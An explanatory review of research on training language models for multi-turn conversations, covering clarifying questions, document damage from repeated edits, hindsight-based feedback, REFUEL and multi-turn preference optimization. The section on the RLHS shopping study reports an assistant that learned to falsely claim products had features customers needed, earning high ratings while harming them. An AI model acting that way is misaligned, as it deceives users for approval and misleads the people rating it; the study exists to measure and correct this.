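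Acceptance is still a useful signal for a weak model. Fang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with estimated acceptance as its only reward. In the version that used the writer's earlier choices, acceptance rose from about 1% to 10%, and the estimated repair effort fell by about a fifth. But the test articles continued the same way whatever the model suggested, so a suggestion that led the writer in a bad direction couldn't harm the rest of the article. Fang and colleagues leave dependencies between suggestions to future work.

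### Damage from repeated editing

Most documents go through many rounds of changes after the first draft. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on repeated edits to real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each edit was paired with one that reversed it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference counts as damage. Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits.

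The table compares the measured scores with what would remain if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, at the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model tested, and it still lost almost a fifth of the content. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can't reliably rank models for long work. About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, with near-perfect ones in between, so a user who checked two or three edits could easily find nothing wrong.

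This problem differs from the one in the article example. Every edit took place in a fresh session, so the models had no conversation to plan for, and perfect edits would have produced a perfect document. A single-turn reward could in principle fix this if the scorer noticed every changed figure in a long file. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o ended at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5%.

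Repeated revision may even improve a text when improvement is the aim. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model rewrote a story in response to another's criticism, and the critic's average score for the whole story rose after every round. But the critic's prompt included the old version, its evaluation, and a question about whether the new version was an improvement, which may have encouraged higher scores.

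### Where the evidence is missing

Research on training for multi-turn writing often relies on BLEU, a score that is poorly suited to measuring coherence. Both Wu and colleagues' simulations and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) use BLEU to compare the finished draft with an existing article, based on the short runs of words that the two texts share. Moving the conclusion to the top would hardly change a draft's score, because almost all of those runs would remain intact.

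*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) instead evaluates AI-written scientific text by how much a human co-writer changes it. This comes closer to measuring the burden on the user, but a light edit can also mean the co-writer missed a problem or didn't care enough to fix it.

None of these studies has people write long documents with models trained at the reply level and at the conversation level, then asks independent readers to rate the documents' coherence. The documents would need to be several thousand words long, because a writer can reread all of a 500-word text and fix poor transitions between replies herself.

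## Can raters judge a reply without seeing what follows it?

The annotator in the boiler example scored the draft above the clarifying question, although asking led to better results on average. If she had known this and scored the replies accordingly, even a greedy policy would have learned to ask. So whether single-turn training is short-sighted depends partly on what raters consider when comparing two replies.

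To judge a clarifying question, an annotator has to predict what the user would answer, whether the model would make good use of the answer, and how much a wrong guess about the user's meaning would hurt, whereas a complete answer is already there to read. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators therefore tend to prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question. They think this may be why chat models often answer ambiguous requests directly. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered a query about "football" as though the word had only one meaning.

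### Letting annotators answer the question first

One remedy is to collect double-turn preferences. An annotator sees a query and several candidate replies, some direct answers and some clarifying questions. She answers each question according to what she meant by the query, reads the model's next reply, and only then judges the candidates by whether she got the answer she wanted. Several annotators do this for each query because they may interpret it differently. The candidate that satisfies the most annotators wins, and ties go to the direct answer.

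Suppose five annotators ask when the football season starts, and three of them mean American football. A direct answer about American football satisfies 60% of them. If asking which sport they mean leads to the right answer for four of the five, it satisfies 80% and wins. If it leads to the right answer for only three, the two replies tie and the direct answer wins. Because the extra turn matters only in a tie, asking can win by helping one more person, even though all five have to take that turn.

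Zhang and colleagues simulated the annotators. They took real Google queries for which several people had marked answers, and created one simulated user for each distinct answer. They fine-tuned three small models to ask clarifying questions, sampled six questions per query, and used DPO to train the models on pairs of these questions. In one version, they ranked the questions with an off-the-shelf reward model trained on over 3.8 million single-turn preferences. In another, they ranked the same questions by their double-turn outcomes, so only the labels differed.

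The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test queries. F1 scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's answers match the set of answers people wanted.

| Model | Always answers directly | Asks, no preference training | Asks, single-turn labels | Asks, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

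Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-turn labels. Llama 3 and Gemma scored about the same with single-turn labels as with no preference training.

This is good evidence that a single-turn reward model is poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. It doesn't show that raters undervalue questions compared with answers, because every candidate in this comparison was a question. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, but they used only double-turn labels for the preference training. Those models asked a question about 60% of the time and scored three to four points higher than models that always answered directly.

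Double-turn labels also helped more on queries with only one correct answer, where clarifying questions should matter less. They added about seven points over single-turn labels on these queries, compared with 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear. But their simulated users knew the correct answer before they replied. Although the team discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply can still give a strong hint. Real people who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so the improvement would probably be smaller with them.

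A rater who reads only a question also can't tell how well the model will handle the user's answer. The main experiment used separate models to ask the question and to use the reply. When the team merged the two into one model, the F1 score for Llama 2 fell from 32.8 to 28.7, about what single-turn labels had achieved with separate models. The merged Llama 3 and Gemma models kept more of their gains.

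### Code that nobody asked for

Wu and colleagues describe two replies to a simulated user who asked for a function to tokenize a text file, or split it into words, using NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The base model wrote the function straight away, but its code also converted the text to lowercase, stripped the punctuation and removed stopwords (very common words such as "the"), which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM instead asked which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors and whether the package was installed.

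The user later corrected the base model's assumptions, but the final code was still wrong. CollabLLM's final code passed every test, and its conversation used fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues then scored the two opening replies in several ways.

| Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply, rated by a language model | Prefers the code |
| Correctness of the solution so far | Zero for both |
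| Correctness plus efficiency and engagement | Slightly prefers the questions |
| The same combined score after two or three more simulated turns | Clearly prefers the questions |

Both zeros are accurate, since one reply contained wrong code and the other contained none. A more careful correctness check would therefore not have helped. Because the scores are equal, training favors neither reply, and the difference between them appears only once the conversation continues.

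The helpfulness judge's mistake was easier to avoid. A programmer could have noticed that the user never asked to remove stopwords, and marked the code down without seeing any later turn. The judge was a language model, and Wu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method. The example shows that a judge of immediate helpfulness can prefer the worse reply, but we can't infer from it how often human raters do.

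### High ratings for bad advice

Sometimes the outcome comes after the conversation ends, so even a rater who reads the whole transcript can't see it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS* with simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer can't see the features. The customer asks questions and then buys one product or nothing.

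The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 for a television when a suitable one was available for $800 gets 0.8.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of interactions. For ordinary RLHF, the model made each comparison right after the purchase decision. For reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the model first received the outcome of that decision, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. Each assistant was a small Llama model trained on 10,000 such comparisons.

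Training on immediate feedback produced an assistant that customers liked but shouldn't have trusted. With Llama 2 and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Liang and colleagues report an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase has a utility below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. If nobody had bought anything, the average utility would have been 0. The model had learned to claim that products had the required feature when they didn't. Training with hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18. DPO showed the same pattern, with a utility of −0.51 from immediate feedback and 0.18 from hindsight feedback. RLHF also lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

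The team then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

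People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome, though one was giving much worse advice. For the model trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with the utility people got.

The experiment had 200 participants but only ten scenarios. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so the hundred people who used each model saw the same ten sets of replies. Liang and colleagues found false claims in 80% of the scenarios for the model trained on immediate feedback and in none for the other model. Those claims probably explain most of the difference between the two models' results.

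A rater with the feature table could also have caught the false claims without seeing the outcome. Hindsight helped partly by revealing a fact that was already true. The team could have measured this effect separately by adding raters who saw the table but not the outcome. In the boiler example, the annotator has no such table to check, because the missing information is a preference the user hasn't stated.

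### Why a prediction is a poor thing to reward

Raters in the shopping study gave high ratings because they expected to get a good television. Liang and colleagues call this expectation the foresight value of an interaction. The assistant influences it, because the raters' beliefs about the product come from what the assistant wrote. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the purchase or by making raters too optimistic about it.

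Hindsight removes the second way only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. If the simulator based the world on those claims, then writing "this television has 8K resolution" would give the simulated television 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt when it generates the state of the world. The simulated state may still be inaccurate, but the assistant's claims can't skew it in the assistant's favor.

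How far ahead must the simulation go? Liang and colleagues derive a bound for a simulation that stops after N steps. The estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum error is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10, and 0.05 for N = 50. The bound shrinks quickly in the long run but guarantees very little for a window of two or three turns. Short windows work when most of what matters happens soon, as it does when a customer checks a new television.

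Seeing one outcome can also mislead a rater, because bad decisions sometimes turn out well. Suppose the model in the boiler example is 70% confident of the tone. It should ask, because asking has an expected quality of 0.8 and drafting has 0.78. But a rater who sees one continuation of each reply will see the draft end at 0.9 in 70% of cases, and will prefer it in those cases. The labels then favor drafting by 70 to 30, because they record how often each reply is better but not by how much. Averaging the outcomes for each reply before comparing them fixes this. Zhang and colleagues do this when they rank a question by its average accuracy across all the simulated users.

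### Do raters already look ahead?

Ordinary labels may be less short-sighted than they look if raters already think about how the conversation will continue. Knox and colleagues make this case, suggesting that raters judge by advantage or, equivalently, by its negative, regret.

Their example compares two short paths in a grid, where every step subtracts one point until the traveller reaches a goal. Both paths take two steps, so each has a total reward of −2, but the first heads towards the goal and the second heads away from it. The second path has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. A rater who counts only the reward so far should be indifferent between them, while one who judges by regret should prefer the first path about 98% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. Most people would surely prefer it too.

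If chat raters judge replies this way, their labels already include each reply's effect on later turns, so adding more look-ahead would be redundant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* shows theoretically that, with unlimited comparisons, labels based on regret always identify the best policies, while labels based on accumulated reward sometimes don't.

The objection is serious, but it requires far more of chat raters than of people judging moves in a grid world. Advantage is calculated as if the model will make the best possible choices from the next turn on, so a rater who judges this way would give a question full credit even if the current model tends to ignore the answer. The reply itself can also shape the rater's forecast, as it did in the shopping study.

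Some of the same study's results support Knox and colleagues, though. When people used the more truthful assistant, their average rating hardly changed after they learned the outcome (3.69 before and 3.71 after), and their first ratings correlated with their utility. So people's forecasts seem to have been reasonable when the assistant gave them accurate information. But training changes what the assistant tells them. If false optimism earns higher ratings, the policy will move towards it, and raters who judged the original model reliably may no longer do so with the trained one.

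### Testing what chat raters take into account

Existing single-turn labels can't show whether raters consider what follows a reply. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the different theories of preference are effectively equivalent when there is only one step to judge. A rater who prefers a draft to a question gives the same label whether she ignored the next turn or considered it and decided that the model could safely guess.

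A better test would keep the two replies the same and vary how much the rest of the conversation matters. Researchers could show raters several versions of the boiler conversation, with earlier user messages that make the right tone more or less obvious. With the numbers used earlier, raters who judge by advantage should prefer the question when the chance of guessing the tone right is below 75%, and the draft when it is above. Raters who judge only the reply itself should prefer the draft in every version. Researchers could also make a wrong tone easier to repair, which should make raters who judge by advantage more likely to prefer the draft and have no effect on the others.

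The test would need real outcomes too. Researchers could sample many continuations of each reply, preferably with human users, to estimate its Q-value, then check whether raters' choices predict those values better than a separate rating of immediate helpfulness does. A randomly chosen second group of raters could see several continuations before judging. If both groups gave the same labels, double-turn preferences would add work but no information. If the second group switched to the question much more often, the ordinary labels would be short-sighted in the way Zhang and colleagues suspect.

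Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran similar randomized experiments in a grid-world delivery game. Participants learned how the game was scored and then chose between pairs of paths. Some saw each path's accumulated reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but seeing either measure shifted their choices towards it. Training people to calculate one of the measures had the same kind of effect. Rewording the question had weaker effects, significant only in some settings.

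So raters may not have one fixed way of judging. The interface and instructions partly determine what they consider, and raters in one chat experiment, described later, were explicitly told to consider the whole conversation. But instructions may not be enough. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another, those who had learned to add up rewards still did so, but those who had learned to judge by regret showed no significant shift towards doing so in the new game. The team suspects that learning regret and then a new game tired people out. Chat annotators face a new user and often a new subject with every item, so looking ahead is probably at least as hard for them.

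## Does it matter whose earlier replies the model is trained on?

Even with better raters, a model is often trained on conversations whose earlier replies came from a different model or an older version of itself. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, for example, other models wrote the intermediate replies. But in use, a model has to continue from its own replies, including the bad ones.

Suppose a model learns to revise letters from conversations in which a stronger model wrote the first draft. The users in those conversations mostly ask for small changes. When the weaker model is deployed, it writes a worse first draft, and the user complains that it misunderstood her. The model saw few such complaints in training. This is an example of covariate shift, a difference between the conversations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Covariate shift is separate from myopia, because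 a model that correctly accounts for how its replies affect later turns could still handle complaints badly if it had few examples to learn from.

### How errors can build up

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving a bad reply at any turn, as long as the conversation resembles its training data. If it has learned to recover from mistakes, a five-turn conversation contains 0.25 bad replies on average and a ten-turn conversation contains 0.5. If it never recovers, every reply after the first mistake is also bad, and the averages rise to 0.7 and 2.4, so doubling the length more than triples the number of bad replies.

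Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a general version of this for dialogue. Let εᵢ measure how much the trained policy's choices at turn i differ from those of the policy that produced the histories, with turns numbered from 0. Over H turns, the total rewards of the two policies differ by at most

R_max × [ H·ε₀ + (H − 1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε_{H−1} ]

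where R_max is the largest possible reward at one turn. An early difference counts most because it changes every later history. If ε is the same at every turn, the bracket equals 15ε for five turns and 55ε for ten. The bound covers only the worst case, though, and it limits differences in both directions. Training is supposed to change the policy, and the new conversations may be better than the old ones.

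*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) provides some direct evidence that a student agent's history drifts away from an expert's, even when the student has been trained to imitate the expert. The paper converted both agents' histories into numerical representations and measured the distance between them at each turn. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Most chats are much shorter than that, and the distance doesn't show whether the student's work got worse.

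The usual remedy comes from imitation learning and is older than chat models. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes two versions. In DAgger, the learner acts, and an expert then labels the situations it reached. AggreVaTe labels such situations with the loss that follows, so it deals with both covariate shift and myopia. REFUEL does something similar for conversations.

### How REFUEL works

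REFUEL is the method that Gao and colleagues introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*. Each training item takes five steps:

1. Take an opening message from a dataset, and pick a conversation length H from one to five turns and a turn h within it.
2. Let the current policy talk to the simulated user for H turns.
3. Return to turn h, keep everything before it, and sample a second reply there.
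4. Continue from the second reply to turn H, again with the current policy and the simulated user.
5. Score both finished conversations with a reward model, and train on the difference.

The two conversations share a history s and differ from turn h onwards, where one has reply y and the other has y′. The policy helped to write s, which addresses covariate shift. Because the score comes at the end, each reply gets credit or blame for what followed, which addresses myopia.

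The final reward from a single rollout is a noisy but unbiased estimate of a reply's Q-value, so the difference between two such rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Q-values. In the boiler example at even odds, asking ends at 0.8 and drafting ends at either 0.9 or 0.5. Subtracting the drafting reward from the asking reward gives −0.1 or +0.3 for a single pair. These average to 0.1, which is the difference between the Q-values of 0.8 and 0.7.

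REFUEL uses these differences to change the policy directly. Suppose we want a new policy with high Q-values but also want to penalize drift from the current policy π_t, with a penalty of strength 1/η. The best new policy is

π_new(y | s) = π_t(y | s) × exp( η·Q(s, y) ) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible reply, but it is the same for y and y′, so it cancels when we take logarithms and subtract:

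(1/η) × [ ln( π_new(y | s) / π_t(y | s) ) − ln( π_new(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s) ) ] = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

REFUEL puts the difference in final rewards on the right side of the equation and adjusts the policy to minimize the squared error between the two sides. Squared error suits noisy targets because the best fit is their average. If η is 10 and the boiler model used to draft 90% of the time and ask 10% of the time, a reward gap of 0.1 in favor of asking multiplies the odds of asking by e, or about 2.7. This raises the chance that it asks from 10% to 23%.

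REFUEL fits the size of the difference in reward between two conversations, not just which one won, so it doesn't favor a draft that usually wins by a little but sometimes loses by a lot.

Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations and replies are well covered by the training data, provided the fit is accurate and training runs for enough iterations. Coverage matters in practice because a model that never opens with a question produces no pair containing one, so it can't learn that asking would have been better. The main experiment used only two iterations, so we can conclude little about its results from the guarantee.

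### Separating the two causes

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's conversations with those of the original. The figures below are win rates averaged over five turns, so 50% means no improvement. The old histories came from UltraInteract, a dataset built around complex reasoning tasks. The team used three optimizers: DPO, RLOO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several sampled replies) and REBEL, which makes the same kind of fit as REFUEL but for single replies. In every column, the model wrote the replies being compared.

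| Optimizer | Old histories, last reply scored | Own histories, last reply scored | Old histories, future reward | Own histories, future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 44.3% | 48.0% | 50.2% | not tested |
| DPO | 51.6% | 53.7% | 52.7% | not tested |
| REBEL | 51.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

With REBEL, using the model's own histories and using future reward each added about 2.7 points, and both together added 5.1. The two problems therefore seem to be about equally large with REBEL and mostly separate. The two gains differed more with the other optimizers. With RLOO, own histories added 3.7 points and future reward added 5.9. With DPO, they added 2.0 and 1.1.

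Gao and colleagues write that methods using the model's own histories consistently beat those using old ones, which holds when both use the same reward. But with RLOO, using future reward on old histories did better than using last-reply scores on the model's own histories, and with REBEL the two tied. So the experiment doesn't show that the source of the histories matters more than how far ahead the reward extends.

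Most of these gaps are also small compared with the noise. Each turn's win rate comes from 500 dialogues and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The averages are somewhat more precise, but not five times as informative, because they reuse the same dialogues. Training on the model's own histories helped with all three optimizers, which is stronger evidence than any single gain.

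### Better late turns, worse first replies

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, old histories, last reply scored | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REBEL, own histories, last reply scored | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL, second iteration | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no extra training | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

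REBEL trained on old histories initially beat the original model but later lost that entire advantage. REFUEL trailed REBEL by 4.8 points at turn 1 and led it by 10.2 at turn 5. The turn 5 gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the turn 1 gap could easily be noise. If the turn 1 gap is real, people who ask a single question would get better replies from REBEL. REFUEL also outscored the much larger Llama model at turns 4 and 5, although the larger model had the higher average, 61.2% to 56.6%.

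The second row is harder to interpret because the models that trained on their own histories also trained on longer conversations. In the old data, 54% of the conversations had one turn and only 3% had five, whereas the simulated conversations were split evenly among lengths of one to five turns. With last-reply scoring, the model using its own histories therefore trained on about six times as many turn-5 replies and far fewer turn-1 replies. That alone could explain why it was worse at turn 1 and better at turn 5. Also, more than half of the old conversations had no earlier replies, so covariate shift couldn't affect them.

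The comparison between REFUEL and the first row is fairer because the two train on a similar mix of turns. REFUEL picks a random turn within each conversation, so early turns come up more often. Its sampling rule implies that about 46% of its training pairs concern turn 1 and 4% concern turn 5, close to the 54% and 3% for REBEL on old histories. Extra training on turn 5 therefore can't explain much of REFUEL's 10-point lead there. But the lead reflects both of REFUEL's changes, so it can't be attributed to the use of its own histories alone.

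Another complication is that the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-it, simulated the user with the same prompt in both training and testing. REFUEL was trained on conversations with this simulated user, while the version of REBEL trained on old histories with last-reply scores was not. Some of REFUEL's gain over that version may come from learning how this one simulator talks.

### When the user's questions are fixed

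Gao and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids this problem. They gave the model the user's messages from existing dialogues, in order, regardless of what it replied, and the model still had to continue from its own earlier replies. GPT-4 again compared 500 dialogues per dataset with the original model's.

| Method | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, old histories, last reply scored | 74.5% | 67.2% |
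| RLOO, own histories, last reply scored | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| RLOO, old histories, future reward | 76.2% | 33.3% |
| REBEL, old histories, last reply scored | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| REBEL, own histories, last reply scored | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| REBEL, old histories, future reward | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| REFUEL | 82.8% | 79.6% |

When the user's messages were fixed in advance, training on the model's own earlier replies added about half a point on Anthropic's dialogues and 3 points on UltraInteract. We would expect a smaller effect in this setting, because the user can't complain about a bad reply. REFUEL still came first on both datasets.

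On UltraInteract, models trained with future reward on old histories lost about two-thirds of their comparisons with the model they started from, although the same approach worked normally on Anthropic's dialogues. Their reward model scores also fell, to about −0.26 compared with 0.78 or more for the other methods, so the policy wasn't exploiting the reward model. Something in the training itself seems to have failed, which Gao and colleagues don't explain in their discussion of the results. The method's poor performance on UltraInteract is therefore weak evidence for using the model's own histories.

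### Practising with mistakes that nobody notices

Training a model on its own histories should help it recover from its errors, but only if something in training penalizes a failure to recover. One of REFUEL's example conversations shows how this can fail. The user asks how many square tiles will cover a room 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm and uses the resulting wrong area in all five turns. The simulated user keeps suggesting other tile sizes and never points out the error. Gao and colleagues present this conversation as a good one because, unlike the baselines, the model doesn't repeat earlier calculations. This is only one example, but it contains the kind of early mistake that training a model on its own histories is supposed to help with.

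The simulator wasn't designed to catch such errors. It was prompted to pretend to be the user and write her next question, with no goal or correct answer to check against. It was also poorly suited to testing a model that asks clarifying questions, since the prompt called for another question rather than an answer. The experiment therefore measures whether GPT-4 judged the conversation to be good, which could differ a lot from whether a person got the help she wanted.

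Wang and colleagues tested how much the simulated user matters. They trained Gemma-3-4B-IT in three ways and measured accuracy on maths conversations and BLEU, a word-overlap score, on document editing.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Old histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Own histories, ordinary simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Own histories, fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

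With an ordinary user simulator, training on histories containing the model's own replies improved its maths but left it worse at editing than before training. Wang and colleagues blame simulators that accept bad edits too readily. When they fine-tuned the simulator, the model became better at editing than before training. They describe this fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behavior, but the conversations they used came from a larger language model playing the user. The maths gain isn't purely an effect of whose replies the model saw, because only the interactive versions, which used the model's own histories instead of old ones, scored a reply after further turns.

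### How recent do the histories have to be?

Another model's replies don't always make a conversation harder to continue. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last. They compared this with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply. They ran 72 pairings of nine commercial and open models on each of two tests, one with questions about a passage and one with instructions that accumulated over the conversation.

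The switch made a statistically significant difference in 34 of the 144 cases, where chance would produce about seven. In 25 of them, the second model did better with the other model's history than with its own. GPT-5-nano met all the instructions 13 points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, though some of this gain may come from Sonnet handling the early instructions better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano. The models were not trained on these histories, so the results don't measure the effect of training, but they suggest that good histories from a stronger model can make a weaker model look better than it will be in its own conversations.

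Collecting a model's own conversations once may capture most of the benefit of training on them, at least when training doesn't change the model very much. *DRIFT* (2026) collects the conversations before training and then weights them during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score across its benchmarks from 64.8% to 68.3%, slightly more than a method that kept generating new conversations throughout. With a 3B model, collecting new conversations halfway through training gave a final average of 61.2%, compared with 60.5% without them.

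Companies that retrain on logs of real use may already have such histories. According to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), companies commonly release a model, log its conversations for days or weeks, retrain it offline on those logs and release it again. The histories then contain replies from a recent version of the same model and messages from real users. The model still moves away from the logged conversations during each round of retraining, but the next release produces new ones.

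## What changes when training rewards the whole conversation?

Training a model on its own conversation histories gives it practice with the situations it will meet in use, but what it learns still depends on the reward. REFUEL rewards a reply with the score of the finished conversation. Other researchers compare whole conversations, simulate a few turns after each reply, or train a second model to predict the outcome.

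### Comparing finished conversations

Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collect one judgement for each pair of conversations. The policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting point, and a judge picks the better one. Nobody rates the individual replies, so the training algorithm has to work out which ones helped. It uses a Q-value made from preferences instead of rewards:

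Q(s, y) = the average of [ P(c preferred to c′) − α·D ]

Here c is a finished conversation in which the policy gives reply y in state s and then continues as usual, and c′ is a finished conversation by a rival policy. D is the policy's KL divergence from the model it started from, summed from this turn to the end, and α sets the strength of the penalty on D. During training, the rival is the current policy itself. Apart from the penalty, a reply's Q-value is then the chance that a conversation containing it beats a typical conversation by the same model.

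Take the boiler example at even odds, with a model that asks about the tone 10% of the time and drafts immediately the other 90%. Suppose the judge is more consistent when the gap in quality is larger: it prefers a result of 0.8 to one of 0.5 in 82% of comparisons, and a result of 0.8 to one of 0.9 in 38%. Conversations that open with the question then beat the model's typical conversation 59% of the time, while those that open with a draft win 49%. The update makes the winning reply more likely:

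π_new(y | s) ∝ π₀(y | s)^(αη) × π_t(y | s)^(1−αη) × exp( η·Q(s, y) )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η is the step size. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the original model π₀ and the current policy π_t. REFUEL's update has the same last factor, except that its Q is an expected score, while Q here is a chance of winning.

Each conversation is now compared with one that starts from the beginning, not from state s. In the flood article example, a rater comparing two cramped article bodies couldn't show that the introduction was the problem. When whole conversations are compared, the article with the six-cause introduction loses to articles that may have opened with one cause.

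Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose conversations no other policy can beat more than half the time. This goal makes sense even when preferences are circular. For example, a judge might prefer lectures to quizzes, quizzes to discussions, and discussions to lectures, which no set of scores can represent. Shani and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates, but the proof assumes exact Q-values. With a language model, they estimate these values with a second network and drop the factor that keeps the policy close to its current version.

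Preferences count a narrow win as much as a wide one. If the judge always picked the better result, asking would beat drafting only when the model guessed the tone wrong, so training would favor drafting once the model was more than 50% sure of the tone. To maximize quality, the model should keep asking until it is 75% sure. With the less consistent judge in the example above, the threshold is 72%, because that judge picks the better result more often when the gap in quality is larger.

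Shani and colleagues call this method Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). A variant, MTPO-τ, generates the conversations with a mixture of the current and original models, which keeps them more varied. They also built a more conventional version, multi-turn RLHF, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the same kind of comparison and then maximizes its score. That reward model stays fixed, whereas MTPO's win rates change as the rival improves.

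### A teacher and a simulated student

The team tested these methods in an invented task called Education Dialogue. A teacher explains a topic, for example photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student who prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work. The teacher doesn't know the preference at first, and some students become anxious or rude if the teacher ignores it. The team used Google's Gemini Ultra to generate the initial conversations, then trained small T5 language models on them to play the teacher and the student.

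Gemini Ultra also judged the lessons. Its prompt described a good lesson by features "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear explanations, enthusiasm and room for questions. The judge was given the whole conversation, but nobody tested whether the student had learned anything.

Shani and colleagues compared their methods with two kinds of single-turn training. In both, the teacher model wrote two candidate replies at a turn.

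- For the *single-turn-reward* baseline, Gemini saw the conversation so far and the two replies, and predicted which would lead to a better interaction. This is the case mentioned earlier of raters who were told to consider the whole conversation, though the rater was a model.
- For the *single-turn-value* baseline, the team continued the conversation from both replies and had the judge compare the finished versions, so the labels reflected what actually followed.

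The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the method named first, across 1,000 conversations for each comparison. Single-turn RLHF is the version with predicted labels, and the starting model was fine-tuned only on example conversations.

| Comparison | 770M-parameter model | 3B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF over the starting model | 79% | 71% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over the starting model | 84% | 90% |
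| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The 95% may be slightly too high, because the paper also lists the reverse preference as 6.9%, which would make it 93%.

The gap between conversation-level training and single-turn RLHF was wider for the larger model, partly because single-turn RLHF improved less on its starting model at that size. Two model sizes are also too few to establish that conversation-level training helps larger models more.

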